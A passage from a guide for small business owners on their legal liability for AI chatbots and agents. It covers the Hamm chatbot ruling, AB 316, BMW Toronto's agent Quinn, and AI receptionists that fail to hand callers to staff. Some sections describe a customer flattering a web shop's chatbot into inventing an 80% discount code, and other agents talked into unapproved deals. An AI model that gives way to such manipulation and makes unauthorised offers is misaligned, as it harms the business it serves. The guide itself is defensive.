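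The association built its case on three short questions and did not have to show that any patient had believed the answers. The Act covers statements that are *capable* of influencing a decision, and the offer of an appointment after each answer made the link to sales plain. A business owner can therefore face a complaint from someone who never intended to buy.

### Leading questions and the appeal

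The court left open whether a business is responsible for a false answer that a user provokes with a loaded or leading question. It did not have to decide, because it considered all three questions neutral, including the first, which named the exact title and invited the chatbot to agree. An owner should therefore assume that a plain yes-or-no question counts as neutral.

A question such as "Since Dr. Rick is a certified surgeon, can he do my facelift in May?" is less clear-cut. A consumer association would find it harder to base a case on it, but a patient who had misunderstood a television programme might ask it in good faith. The safest agent corrects the false premise before discussing dates. Customers who deliberately push an agent into an offer are a different problem.

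The judgment is not yet final. The court gave Aesthetify leave to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because, as CMS explains, the case depends on new legal questions about who is responsible for a chatbot's false information. In June 2026, DLA Piper described the case as on appeal, but leave only permits an appeal, and it is unclear whether the clinic has filed one.

The ruling comes from a senior court but is a first-instance decision because, as Härting explains, German law sends this type of consumer action straight to a higher regional court. If the Federal Court of Justice hears the case, it could uphold the outcome for different reasons. For instance, it might make liability depend on what the clinic could have foreseen. Aesthetify would still lose under that test if the judges agreed that the question was an obvious one to expect.

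Other courts may well follow the Hamm approach in the meantime. Eckert expects Swiss judges to reach a similar conclusion under their own unfair competition law. Later in May, a Munich court treated statements in Google's AI search summaries as Google's own, according to Enyo Law's *German Regional Court holds that Google is liable for answers* (2026).

### California's AB 316

California barred the autonomy defence in a 2025 law, AB 316, which applies to civil cases in which someone claims that an AI system harmed them. According to DLA Piper, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" the system may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The word "used" matters most to small businesses because it covers an owner who rents a finished product and has never changed it.

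The law takes away one defence but leaves others. Defendants may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and comparative fault. Suppose a Californian clinic's chatbot invents a qualification, and a patient sues after a treatment goes wrong. The clinic could not argue that the chatbot acted by itself. It could still argue any of the following:

- **Causation:** the patient had already booked and paid before she asked the chatbot anything.
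- **Foreseeability:** no careful clinic would have expected the chatbot to give this answer.
- **Comparative fault:** somebody else, such as the vendor or the patient, was partly to blame.

The patient would also have to establish a legal ground for her claim, such as negligence. A careful owner is therefore better off under AB 316 than under the Hamm ruling, because evidence of thorough testing could support the owner's argument about foreseeability. But that argument would be weak if the agent had failed on a question that nearly every customer asks.

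DLA Piper knew of no American decision on facts like Aesthetify's when it wrote in June 2026. The nearest cases were complaints that a chatbot's output amounted to practising medicine or law without a licence. The firm thinks the German and Canadian decisions may signal a trend towards holding companies "strictly liable" for what their website chatbots tell customers, meaning liable however careful the companies were. Strict liability describes the German ruling fairly well, though that case concerned an injunction and €260, not damages. The Canadian tribunal awarded damages, but only after finding that Air Canada had been careless.

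### Testing the obvious questions before launch

The court's reasoning suggests a test for any small business. Before the agent goes live, the owner should list the questions customers ask before buying and put them to the agent herself. For a clinic, a driving instructor or an electrician, the list should include questions about qualifications. A plumber's customers will ask whether he is insured and licensed to work on gas boilers, and a bakery's customers will ask whether its products contain nuts.

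The best questions for testing an agent are ones where the flattering answer is false. For example, a plumber who does not work on gas can ask the agent whether the business does gas work. Owners tend to ask about services they do offer, and an agent that says yes to everything will pass that test.

She should also ask each question in several ways, since Aesthetify's chatbot gave a different title each time the wording changed. Repetition matters too. Suppose an agent answers a question falsely one time in twenty. If she asks it once, she has a 5% chance of seeing the error. If she asks it twenty times, the chance rises to about 64%:

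1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

She would need about sixty attempts for a 95% chance. This assumes the attempts are independent, which is roughly true if she starts a new chat every time.

Few owners will ask the agent about every subject sixty times, so testing will find common errors but miss many rare ones. An owner should not rely on testing for the few facts where one false answer could harm someone or break the law. For these, as with refund terms, the agent should send only wording she has approved and pass any further question to her. She can then use her testing time to check that the agent does this.

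Lawyers who advise small practices have come to similar conclusions. ZWP's *Wer steht ein für das, was die KI sagt oder empfiehlt?* (2026), a checklist for German dentists written after the ruling, recommends that a practice decide who checks and approves AI output and what it will never use unchecked, particularly statements about risks, services and qualifications. Approving each reply of a live chatbot would mean giving up instant answers, but a dentist can approve in advance the few sentences it may use on those three subjects and let it answer freely about parking and opening hours.

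The test also needs repeating, because an answer that was correct at launch can become wrong when a new employee joins, a web page is edited or the vendor updates its model. Klingebiel recommends continued monitoring and spot checks, along with topic filters and handover to a person. For a small shop, ten minutes a month with the same list of questions would be a reasonable start. The owner should keep the dated results in case she ever has to show that she took care.

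### Who pays: the business, the vendor or the insurer

Aesthetify was the only defendant in Hamm, so the company that built the chatbot owed the association nothing under the judgment. Aesthetify had to pay the association's €260 and the costs of the case, and it would also have to pay any future fine. Its managing directors, who are also its public faces, could in theory be detained.

A vendor may still have to pay. The rule that a business answers for its contractors concerns what the business owes to outsiders. Whether it can recover that money from the vendor depends on their contract, which the court had no reason to examine. In California, an owner might also reduce the damages she owes by showing that the vendor was partly at fault. But DLA Piper doubts that businesses will be able to argue that a developer or vendor is *solely* responsible for what a chatbot tells consumers.

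An owner who commissions a chatbot, as Aesthetify said it did, is in the better position to negotiate. She can give the builder her list of obvious questions and make payment depend on correct answers to them. If the chatbot later gets one wrong, she can point to a written standard. She can also ask for an indemnity, a promise by the builder to cover her losses if its work leads to a claim.

A florist who subscribes to a ready-made agent will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms, so she should read the liability clause before she connects the agent to her shop. If the clause limits the vendor's liability to one month's fee and she pays £40 a month, she can recover at most £40 under the contract, however expensive the mistake. She should also check whether the terms make her responsible for reviewing the agent's output. If they do, the vendor can argue that she should have caught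 the error.

An insurance policy that pays only when a customer wins compensation would have paid nothing in the Aesthetify case, because the case involved no damages. The clinic's expenses were legal costs, the association's €260 and the work of changing the chatbot. A policy might cover some of these, but only if it includes claims for an injunction.

An owner should ask her insurer, in writing, whether her policy covers false statements by an AI agent on her website, and whether it pays for legal defence when nobody is claiming damages. She should ask again at each renewal, because the insurer can add an AI exclusion to a policy that used to cover any misleading statement by the business. If the policy covers neither, she bears the whole risk, and the cheapest way to reduce it is to stop the agent from discussing qualifications, safety and other high-stakes subjects.

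## Discounts and offers the owner never approved: a UK web shop and BMW Toronto

A business can face damages or an injunction if its agent gets a fact wrong. It can lose more if the agent names a price, because a customer who accepts an offer may have a contract. Damages for breach of contract, unlike those Jake Moffatt received, put customers where they would have been if the business had kept its promise. If an agent promised a customer 80% off a large order, those damages could be thousands of pounds.

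In 2026, AI agents at a small British web shop and a Canadian car dealership made offers that nobody had approved. No court has ruled on either case, so what the law would have required is partly a matter of opinion.

### An hour of flattery

The owner of the web shop described the case in an anonymous post on a Reddit forum for legal advice on 6 February 2026. Everything known about the case comes from him. The customer has not given his side, and nobody has published the chat.

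The shop's chatbot answered questions between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m., when the owner was away. It could also register orders and collect contact details. According to dev.ua's *A shopper in Britain convinced an AI assistant*, the owner said the chatbot had worked well for more than six months before one customer spent an hour talking to it. The customer got it to show how good it was at percentages, moved on to percentage discounts on a theoretical order, and pretended to be impressed. The chatbot made up a code for 25% off and later raised the discount to 80%.

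The checkout rejected the code because the shop had never issued it. The customer then paid a deposit on an order of more than £8,000 and, according to Hinojosa, put the code in the order comments. The owner cancelled the order, refunded the deposit and explained that the code was invalid. The customer threatened to sue.

The owner thought the chatbot had been trying to impress the customer. A simpler explanation is that after an hour the conversation was largely about discounts, so offering an even larger discount was a plausible way to continue. An agent that ran a trial shop for the AI company Anthropic also gave discounts to customers who talked it into them.

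Earlier, in 2023, a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a Tahoe, a large SUV, for $1. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* says the user tricked the chatbot into the deal, as the British customer appears to have done.

### Quinn and the loan balance

Zack Giacomelli, a funeral director, bought a used 2021 BMW X3 from BMW Toronto in 2023. When the car needed expensive repairs, he asked whether the dealership would buy it back. After he sent an online enquiry, he began texting with "Quinn", who seemed to work there. Quinn was an AI agent but never said so, according to Carscoops' *A BMW Dealership Let An AI Make Offers, It Cost Them $7,000*.

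Quinn offered C$27,162.79, exactly what Giacomelli still owed on his car loan. The text message promised "no money owing, and no cash back", according to The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*. Giacomelli was happy with the offer but asked for more to see what would happen. His counteroffer was C$28,500 according to Jalopnik and C$28,000 according to The Autopian. Quinn replied that the amount seemed reasonable and that "the team" would consider it. It also wrote, "Let's lock in today at 3:30."

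Moments later, a salesperson phoned to withdraw the offer. He said that Quinn was a chatbot and had made a mistake, and that the dealership would pay at most C$20,000.

Giacomelli went to CBC, Canada's public broadcaster. After CBC contacted the dealership, the dealership reinstated the offer of C$27,162.79, and he accepted immediately. The sales manager, Scott Shadbolt, said the dealership wanted to "do right" by Giacomelli (Edelstein, 2026, *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*). Shadbolt explained that an employee's miscommunication had led Quinn to mistake the loan balance for the price the dealership was willing to pay.

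He also said the dealership had never programmed Quinn to negotiate, only to relay offers that staff had made. From now on, only staff will present buy-back offers, and the dealership will make sure customers know when they are dealing with AI.

Quinn had not valued the car at all; it had given a figure that correctly answered a different question. A check that only searched the customer's file for the number would have passed it.

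### Offer and acceptance

A contract requires one side to make an offer and the other to accept it. In English law, a web shop listing goods at a price is usually only inviting customers to make offers. The customer's order is the offer, and the shop accepts it by confirming or dispatching the order, depending on its terms. On this view, the British customer offered to buy the goods at 80% off, and the owner refused. This is the owner's simplest argument because it does not depend on what the chatbot was allowed to promise.

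The customer could reply that the chatbot had already made him a firm offer, which he accepted by ordering and paying a deposit. Offers made through a machine can bind its owner. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) discussed two English examples in *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute about automated cryptocurrency trades. In a 1971 car park case, Lord Denning held that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by having it ready to take money, and that the driver accepts by paying. In 2007, the High Court held that insurers had to honour policies that a program had issued for them, even if the insurers did not yet know about those policies.

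Both businesses had set up their machines to make contracts. The web shop's equivalent was its checkout, which rejected the code.

The deposit complicates this a little, because it is unclear what total the customer saw when he paid it. If he saw the full price, the shop's software may have accepted an order at that price, which he never meant to pay. A court might well conclude that the two sides had not agreed on a price.

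Giacomelli hurt his case by making a counteroffer. In common law, a counteroffer rejects the original offer, and the customer can no longer accept that offer unless the other side renews it. Quinn did not clearly accept the higher figure either, because "the team" still had to consider it. A business can also withdraw an offer that nobody has accepted, as the salesperson did.

Giacomelli could argue that the original offer was still open if he had only asked whether the dealership might go higher, because a question is not a counteroffer. The press reports don't give his exact words. He could also argue that "Let's lock in today at 3:30" either renewed the first offer or accepted his own. Edelstein reports that a lawyer CBC consulted thought Giacomelli could reasonably believe there was an agreement, because Quinn had arranged a meeting. That is a fair reading of the message, but it doesn't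 settle whether the price was C$27,162.79 or C$28,500, and a court may refuse to enforce a contract without a settled price.

Giacomelli had been honest throughout, but on this point his claim was arguably weaker than that of the British customer, who had at least placed an order and paid a deposit.

As Jalopnik suggests, the Air Canada ruling supports Giacomelli on the general point that a business answers for its chatbot. But it probably would not have won him C$27,162.79, because the tribunal awarded damages for misrepresentation, and he had lost almost nothing in the moments between Quinn's message and the phone call. He still had the same car and the same loan. If he had signed for a new car that afternoon because he trusted the offer, he could have claimed for that. He needed a contract to make the dealership pay the promised price.

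The British customer would have the same difficulty. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on how the law applies to new technology, published a statement on harm caused by AI. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the group thinks a court would probably treat a chatbot's statements on a business's website as made by or for that business. But the statement concerns liability outside contract, where a claimant generally has to show a loss. The owner had refunded the whole deposit, so the customer seems to have lost only an hour. An owner who discovers a bad offer should therefore cancel and refund quickly, before the customer spends money relying on it.

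### Authority to name a price

Even if a court found that the customer had accepted an offer, it would still have to decide whether the offer came from the business. The law firm Pinsent Masons says that under English law a sale concluded by an AI agent is binding only if the agent acts within its actual or apparent authority. By the two businesses' accounts, neither agent had actual authority to set the price it offered, so the customers would have had to rely on the agent's apparent authority.

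Quinn appeared to have a good deal of authority. It texted in the dealership's name, asked about the car, confirmed the loan balance and booked an appointment. Customers expect a salesperson who does all this to be able to quote a price. The offer was about 36% above what the dealership would pay, but private sellers often don't know what a dealer will pay for their car. Quinn's reference to "the team" suggested that staff stood behind the first figure, but it also showed Giacomelli that Quinn could not agree to a higher one by itself.

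The web shop's chatbot had less authority. Because it could register orders, a customer might reasonably believe that it could also quote a price or pass on a promotion. Codes for 25% off are common in retail, so a customer who received one after asking once would have a fairly strong case. But a reasonable customer would not expect a shop to take 80% off an £8,000 order, especially when the discount had grown during an hour of compliments.

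Lawyers disagree about whether this is the right test. Tanya Walker, a Toronto litigation lawyer whom Jalopnik quotes on the Air Canada case, says "a bot is just like an employee". The Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a template for national laws from the UN trade law commission, UNCITRAL, treats the software as a tool. Article 7 attributes the software's actions to the person who uses it to carry them out, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. Unexpectedness alone does not prevent this. McDermott takes a position between the two for American law, saying that a chatbot may be a tool and not an agent, but courts can still ask, by analogy with apparent authority, whether the customer reasonably took it for an official channel.

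A customer who relies on apparent authority must show that the shop's conduct made the chatbot's authority believable. If the chatbot's message counts as the shop's own from the start, the owner must show a legal reason not to be bound by it. A claim to the 80% discount would probably fail under either approach. If a chatbot offered a 40% code after ten minutes of ordinary haggling, the outcome could depend on which approach applies.

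UNCITRAL offers countries an optional escape for the owner in Article 8. The customer cannot rely on the software's action if two conditions are met:

- the business could not reasonably have expected the action, and
- the customer knew, or should have known, that the business did not expect it.

BMW Toronto would fail the second condition, because Giacomelli had no reason to think the offer was a surprise to the dealership. The British owner would easily meet it but could have trouble with the first. Six months without incident suggest he could not have expected the discount. But the $1 Tahoe incident was more than two years old by then, and a strict judge might say that anyone who puts a chatbot in a shop should expect customers to push it for discounts. The owner would then lose the protection of Article 8, however badly the customer had behaved. That seems the wrong result, but according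 to UNCITRAL's official guide, the article leaves existing rules on mistake in place, so he could still use those.

### When the buyer knows the price is wrong

A business that states the wrong price is normally bound by it. Otherwise buyers couldn't rely on any price, because the seller could later call it a mistake. The main exception is when the buyer knew the price was wrong, which lawyers call *unilateral mistake* because only one side was mistaken. Browne Jacobson's *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law* cites *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, a 1939 case in which sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant a price per piece. The buyer could not reasonably have thought they meant it, so he could not hold them to it.

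Buyers rarely admit that they knew, but the Singapore Court of Appeal explained that a judge can infer knowledge from the circumstances, including what a reasonable person would have realised. Deliberately ignoring the obvious also counts as knowledge.

If the owner's account is accurate, a judge would probably find that the British customer knew the owner had never agreed to the discount. He spent an hour steering the chatbot from arithmetic to discounts, watched the figure rise to 80%, and then saw the shop's own checkout reject the code. This evidence is strong, although no single part of it is conclusive. Customers may haggle as hard as they like, and discount codes sometimes fail for technical reasons, so an honest customer might well put a rejected code in the order comments.

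Nothing similar counts against Giacomelli. He asked a normal question and received a plausible price from what he took to be an employee. The offer matched his loan to the cent, a natural way to structure the deal because it would pay off the loan in full, though the match might look suspicious in hindsight. If he had a contract, BMW Toronto could not have escaped it by pleading mistake.

The two cases therefore differ in the customer's good faith, but this matters mainly as evidence of what each customer knew. English law has no general duty to negotiate in good faith. A customer who flatters a human assistant into a 15% discount can usually keep it, because the assistant meant to give it and the customer has no reason to think the shop would object. The Hamm court left open whether a business is responsible for a false answer that a user provoked, but in contract law that depends largely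 on what the user knew.

The owner's argument works only if the mistake concerns a term of the contract, such as the price, and not just the reasons for agreeing to it. In *Statoil*, an English case from 2008, one company settled a shipping claim for the wrong amount because its employee had the wrong date for the end of unloading. The other side noticed and kept quiet. The court upheld the settlement because the date was not one of its terms.

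*Quoine* shows how this could hurt someone who relies on software. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. After it failed to update some of its systems, its software began placing orders for two customers to buy ether, a cryptocurrency, at the best price available. Almost the only seller left was B2C2, whose program offered ether at about ten bitcoin each when it had no other prices to go by. That was 250 times the normal rate, according to Asia Law Network. The customers had believed they would trade at close to the market price.

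The majority of judges held that the customers had wrongly assumed the platform would not fail, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract. The software on both sides had worked as its programmers intended. The court also looked at what B2C2's programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had chosen the extreme price mainly to protect his company, not to exploit other people's errors, so the defence of mistake failed.

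There are good reasons to treat a shop owner who says "I never thought the chatbot would give discounts" differently from Quoine's customers, although they too were mistaken about how software would behave. The traders in *Quoine* had chosen to let programs make their contracts, without a chance to review each one, but the web shop had not given its chatbot that job. The court also designed its test for *deterministic* programs, which always give the same output for the same input, whereas a language model can give different answers to the same question. Most importantly, the shop's buyer was a person typing at the time, so nobody needs to work out what a programmer knew years earlier.

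Lord Mance, the one dissenting judge in *Quoine*, would have asked whether an honest and reasonable trader who learned what had happened would at once have seen a fundamental error. This test suits shops better than the majority's. Anyone who read the British chat would see that something had gone wrong, though a stranger reading Quinn's messages would see an ordinary offer for a used car. Because Mance was in the minority, the owner is safer arguing first that he never accepted the order and that the chatbot had no apparent authority, and pleading mistake only if those arguments fail.

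### What each deal would cost

The British owner said the discount would have cost him thousands of pounds. How many depends on what he paid for the goods, which he didn't disclose. Suppose that the goods had a full price of £8,000 and cost him £4,800. Leaving out tax and delivery, his profit on the order is:

profit = full price × (1 − discount) − cost of goods

| Discount | Customer pays | Owner's profit |
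|---|---|---|
| None | £8,000 | £3,200 |
| 10% | £7,200 | £2,400 |
| 25% | £6,000 | £1,200 |
| 40% | £4,800 | £0 |
| 80% | £1,600 | −£3,200 |

At 80% off, the owner would lose £3,200 and would have to sell another £8,000 of goods at full price to recover it. If the £8,000 was instead the price after the discount, the full price was £40,000 and every figure in the table would be five times as large.

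BMW Toronto paid C$7,162.79 more than its own top price of C$20,000. If Quinn had agreed to C$28,500, the difference would have been C$8,500. One text message probably cost the dealership its profit on the car and perhaps more, though it did not necessarily lose money, because dealers usually buy cars for less than they expect to sell them for.

### Limits in the software

A coupon ceiling is a rule in the checkout that rejects any discount above a set level, whatever the agent has written. With a ceiling of 10%, the owner could automatically give away at most £800 on this order. He could reduce that further with a cap of £50 per order. A customer might still place many small orders or share a code with friends, so the owner could also make each code work only once and limit the agent's discounts to a total of £200 a night. He would then lose at most £200 to automatic discounts before he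 wakes up.

The British shop's checkout already did something similar when it refused a code the shop had never issued. As a result, the shop shipped nothing at 80% off, and the owner could decide what to do in the morning. The rejection is also useful evidence that the customer knew something was wrong.

But a coupon ceiling, like a refund cap, does not limit what the agent writes. If a court enforced the promise of 80% off, the owner would owe the full discount even with a 10% ceiling.

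To limit what the agent can promise as well, the owner needs to control where its codes and prices come from. The agent could request a code from the shop's software, which would check the request against the discount ceiling and return a real code or a refusal. A filter would block any message containing a code or percentage that the software had not supplied. The filter should also catch discounts written in words, such as "eighty per cent" or "a fifth of the price", but it is hard to catch every phrasing. It is simpler to let the agent talk about discounts only in sentences the owner has written.

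A spending limit for a car dealer is harder to design. If BMW Toronto had capped purchases at C$40,000, a reasonable limit for a business that buys expensive cars, Quinn's offer would have passed. A better rule would compare each offer with a separate valuation. With a valuation of C$20,000 and a tolerance of 5%, the software would block any offer above C$21,000, limiting any overpayment to C$1,000.

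Even this rule works only if the valuation is right. Quinn's error began with an employee's miscommunication, and if someone had typed the loan balance into the valuation field, the software would have approved the offer. A second rule could hold any offer that exactly equals the customer's loan balance for a person to review. As with coupons, the check has to run before the agent sends the message. A limit on payments would have kept the dealership from paying, but the text would still have gone to Giacomelli.

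Courts may expect businesses to set such limits. Asia Law Network reads *Quoine* as leaving it to the platform's programmer to block trades at abnormal prices. An owner who doesn't limit the prices her software can offer may therefore get little sympathy from a court over a bad sale, unless the buyer knew the price was a mistake.

A notice can also help. Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2* advises businesses to tell users that a chatbot is AI and may be wrong, but Hinojosa thinks this kind of boilerplate should not protect businesses. Customers would find it harder to dispute a specific line above the chat box, such as "Only codes on our offers page are valid". That line would not have helped BMW Toronto as long as the dealership wanted customers to take offers from Quinn.

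### When a person should approve the price

BMW Toronto's new rule is stricter than a spending limit, because Quinn may no longer present buy-back offers at all. *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), by the editor of the trade magazine Canadian Auto Dealer, similarly argues that "authority must match risk", so an agent can answer routine questions and book appointments with little oversight but should not make a binding purchase offer without defined controls and human approval. The editor also points out that human managers overpay for cars all the time. The new rule will not stop an employee from confusing two numbers, but he thinks anyone with basic used-car experience might have caught Quinn's mistake.

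Requiring approval for every price would be excessive for most small shops. Suppose it takes an owner two minutes, worth about £1, to check an offer, and that her agent gets one offer in fifty wrong. If she catches every error, checking pays when the average mistake costs more than £50:

£1 ÷ (1/50) = £50

A florist whose agent can give at most £5 off a bouquet should let it do so without approval. If a wrong offer would lose the business C$7,000, checking every offer would be worthwhile even if only one in a thousand were wrong, since each check would save C$7 on average and take a few minutes at most.

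The same florist should approve wedding quotes herself, because the price is large and depends on details the agent may misunderstand. At night, the agent can take down the date, the number of tables and the customer's budget, and say that the owner will send a price in the morning. It should not give even an estimate, because a customer may later treat it as an offer.

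## Handing a customer over to a person: a stroke patient's failed calls

An agent that leaves prices and policies to the owner is only useful if it can connect customers with her. In 2026, this handover failed for a patient at a doctors' surgery in South Yorkshire. Surgeries are a reasonable comparison for other small firms. Healthwatch Doncaster, the local patient watchdog, explains in *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026) that each surgery is an independent business that chooses its own phone system.

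### Five attempts to book an appointment

The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea* describes a 71-year-old woman recovering from a stroke who wanted to book an appointment. The stroke had left her speech fragmented and affected her right side. She could hold the handset with only one hand, so she needed the speakerphone, but the surgery's AI receptionist asked her not to use it and could not understand her. After several attempts she registered with another practice, and the surgery has since withdrawn the agent.

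Corbeels (2026), in *AI Receptionist Risks for Small Businesses*, described the case to business owners in September and gave the number of attempts as five. The original account is a BBC report. Corbeels also drew on an opinion piece in *Inc.* magazine by Tomas Gorny, who runs the business phone company Nextiva. Gorny argues that the case does not prove AI receptionists are a bad idea. He may be right, but his company has an interest in that conclusion.

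Corbeels cautions that the reporting does not show how often such failures happen, but other patients did have trouble. Another watchdog, Healthwatch Rotherham, found that the agent, called Emma, handled regional accents and speech impediments badly. Landymore (2026), in *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor*, quotes one patient who hung up and did not book. These complaints don't give a failure rate either, because people mostly contact a watchdog when something has gone wrong.

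Emma's vendor, QuantumLoopAI, says the agent transfers any call it can't understand to reception and callers can ask for a member of staff at any time, according to Tech Times UK's *NHS AI Receptionist Can't Understand Yorkshire Accents* (2026). If both features had worked, the stroke patient should have reached a person on her first call, and it is unclear why she didn't. The agent relies on speech recognition to understand a spoken request for a person, so a caller it can't understand may be unable to ask for help.

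Her attempts may also have counted as separate calls. If an agent gives up after four failed questions, the count restarts when a caller hangs up after three and calls back. Another patient told Healthwatch Doncaster that the agent could not understand their answers across four calls. Healthwatch Doncaster also found that many surgeries did not know they could change how their agent handled such callers.

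### What triggers a handover

A trigger is a rule for when the agent must stop and pass the conversation to a person. The most obvious trigger is a customer asking for one. Surgeries that use these agents can set how many times a caller must ask, and some clinicians told Healthwatch Doncaster that once should be enough. That seems right for a shop too. A phone agent should also let callers reach a person by pressing a key, which works even if the agent can't understand what they say.

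Words that signal an emergency are another trigger for a handover, and they differ by trade. SimbaVoice's *How AI Receptionists Should Handle Emergencies*, a vendor's guide, lists a knocked-out tooth for a dentist, a smell of gas for a property manager and an arrest for a lawyer. A word list would miss a tenant who says everyone in the flat has had a headache since the boiler came on, which could mean carbon monoxide. A language model is more likely to recognise that, so the owner should use both a word list and a model.

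Legal threats are harder to sort. In *'Please complain in your own words' rather than relying on AI*, Pye (2026) reports that doctors in Gloucestershire have asked patients to write their own complaints because AI tools can add laws that do not apply. A trigger on words such as "solicitor" or "breach" will therefore send the owner some ordinary complaints too. She should keep it anyway, since reading a few extra complaints takes little time.

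The stroke patient most needed a handoff triggered by repeated failure. Botphonic's *7 Critical AI Receptionist Failure Scenarios*, also from a vendor, recommends limiting how many times the agent repeats a question before it offers a callback or a person. It suggests testing this by staying silent for fifteen seconds, then calling again and mumbling. An owner can do that in a couple of minutes. She should also ask whether the agent counts failures by phone number, so that the count carries over when a customer calls back.

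Speech software can score its confidence that it heard correctly, and the agent can hand over when the score falls below a set level. But the score can be high even when the software is wrong. Cellan-Jones reports in *Dear AI EMMA -You're fired!* that Emma recorded a patient called Peter as "Pizza" at Gordon House, a surgery in West London. Since "pizza" is a common word, the software may well have given it a high score.

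Some designs let callers reach a person even if the agent doesn't notice that it has failed. X-on's *Enhancing equitable access with voice agent* describes surgeries where callers choose at the start between the agent and waiting for a receptionist. A surgery using Emma or a similar agent can also keep a list of phone numbers whose calls always go straight to a person. This would have solved the stroke patient's problem if somebody had added her number, but Healthwatch Doncaster found that almost no patients knew such lists existed. Some surgeries accepted requests to join only by email or online form.

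### What the agent passes on

Gordon House's agent asked the questions on the surgery's online form and put the answers in an inbox for staff. If a patient said "I need medication", the agent did not ask which one, so a receptionist still had to ring back to find out.

A useful handover note contains the customer's name and number, the request in the customer's own words, the reason the agent stopped, and everything the agent told the customer. If the agent has already said that a refund is on its way, the owner needs to know before she rings back and refuses it.

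An AI summary can leave out the important part, so the person taking over should also get the full transcript or recording. One patient quoted in Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026) said that information entered into an AI system had failed to reach the doctor several times, and that things were missed as a result.

### When nobody is on duty

Gordon House ran Emma only during opening hours, when a receptionist could take over. A florist's agent will often have nobody to transfer a call to. In that case it should take a message, rather than say "I'm putting you through" and leave the customer listening to an unanswered phone.

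Urgent messages need to reach someone even at night. Ubie, which sells phone agents to clinics, says an agent should send an emergency call to staff or an on-call provider, or tell the caller to contact the emergency services. A plumber who advertises a 24-hour service needs the agent to ring his mobile, and to ring someone else if he doesn't answer. A florist probably needs only a phone alert for a few kinds of message.

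The agent should also not assume that everyone can open a link. Suppliers told Healthwatch Doncaster that the agent would not automatically transfer a caller who has no smartphone or internet, although a surgery could set it up to do so. Most surgeries had never checked what happens to these callers.

### Handing over too often and too rarely

An agent can hand over too often, as Emma did at the Gordon House surgery. The surgery received 350 to 400 calls a day and had lost five of the six receptionists it had recruited since the previous July. At first Emma ended the rush at 8 a.m., when 25 people would call at once. Then patients discovered that the agent would transfer them if they kept saying "I don't want to speak to you". The queues came back, and the surgery gave the vendor two months' notice. It had prepared carefully, with a trial phone number, staff training and advice from surgeries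 where Emma had worked.

Because of this error, the owner pays for both the agent and the staff time it was supposed to save, and her other customers wait longer.

When an agent hands over too rarely, it harms the customer first and the business later, often without the business knowing why. The stroke patient tried five times to book and then had to change surgeries. Healthwatch Doncaster describes another patient, in serious pain, who was left in tears because the system could not understand her. It told her to go to A&E, the hospital emergency department, and she hung up. The call went into the surgery's figures as answered. Patients who leave for another surgery do not appear in the complaints figures either.

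Staff can suffer too. At one surgery, patients who could not use Emma came to the door before 8 a.m. and took the same-day appointments, leaving none for those still answering Emma's questions on the phone. Patients blamed the receptionists. The surgery stopped same-day bookings in person, which made matters worse, and eventually turned Emma off.

An owner notices every unnecessary handover because it interrupts her, but she rarely hears about the customers who gave up. She will therefore tend to make handover too difficult. Suppose an unnecessary handover takes three minutes of her time, worth £1.50, and losing a customer costs her £60 in profit. She should accept the handover whenever the chance of losing the customer without it is above 2.5%:

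£1.50 ÷ £60 = 0.025

This leaves out the customer's losses, which can be far larger when the call is about health. The owner can uncover hidden problems by counting the callers who hang up before the agent has finished and ringing a few of them back. Healthwatch Doncaster says almost no surgeries count callers who hang up.

A person does not always serve a caller better than an AI agent does. In STAMMA's *Patient experiences*, a caller who stammers described surgery staff rushing them and laughing at them, and would have preferred to book online or by email. The owner should therefore offer customers a way to get help in writing as well as a person on the phone.

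Agents also work well at some surgeries. A practice manager in Barnsley wanted to stop using one early on, but after six months she said she would do it again. According to Healthwatch Doncaster, the successful surgeries assigned someone to read the agent's output and correct its mistakes, which was realistically a full-time job. A florist gets far fewer calls, but she would still need to set aside time for this every week.

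### Messages that should always go to a person

For six kinds of message, the owner should not let the agent judge whether a handover is necessary.

**Medical danger** comes first because a wrong answer can kill. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* reports that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant, did well with textbook emergencies such as strokes but struggled when the danger was less obvious. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting. A newer model may do better, but a beauty salon's agent has no reason to assess symptoms. If a client writes that her eyelids are swelling after a tint, the agent should give her the emergency number and alert the salon. She should not wait for the salon's staff before getting help, because they are not doctors.

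**A threat of self-harm** needs a person because the right response depends on how imminent the danger is, and people often express such threats indirectly. The agent should immediately give the customer the emergency number and a crisis line. The owner may have no training, but she can call the emergency services if she knows who and where the customer is.

**When a product injures a customer**, other customers may be at risk, so the owner has to decide whether to stop selling it. She may also have to tell her insurer and the authorities. The US Consumer Product Safety Act, for example, requires retailers as well as manufacturers to report certain dangerous defects promptly. An agent that treats a shattered candle glass as an ordinary return might give a refund and tell the customer to throw away the glass, which is evidence.

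**A lawyer's letter** usually has a deadline. The consumer association sued Aesthetify after the clinic missed two deadlines. The agent could also admit fault or agree to terms in a friendly reply before the owner has taken legal advice.

A regulator's inquiry can have a deadline too, and giving a false answer may itself be an offence. The agent might invent a safety check or a licence as easily as a refund policy. It also should not decide which customer records an official may see.

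**A journalist's question** should go to the owner because the journalist may publish the reply as the business's official position. The question may also call for a decision that no agent should have the authority to make, such as BMW Toronto's decision to reinstate its offer to Zack Giacomelli after CBC got in touch.

The agent can still reply to these messages at night, using sentences the owner has written in advance.

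| Message | What the agent sends | When the owner hears |
|---|---|---|
| Medical danger | Emergency number | At once |
| Threat of self-harm | Emergency number and crisis line | At once |
| Injury from a product | Advice to get medical help, stop using the product and keep it | At once |
| Lawyer's letter | Confirmation of receipt only | Next morning |
| Regulator's inquiry | Confirmation of receipt only | Next morning |
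| Journalist's question | Confirmation of receipt and a request for the deadline | Same day |

### Legal rights to reach a human

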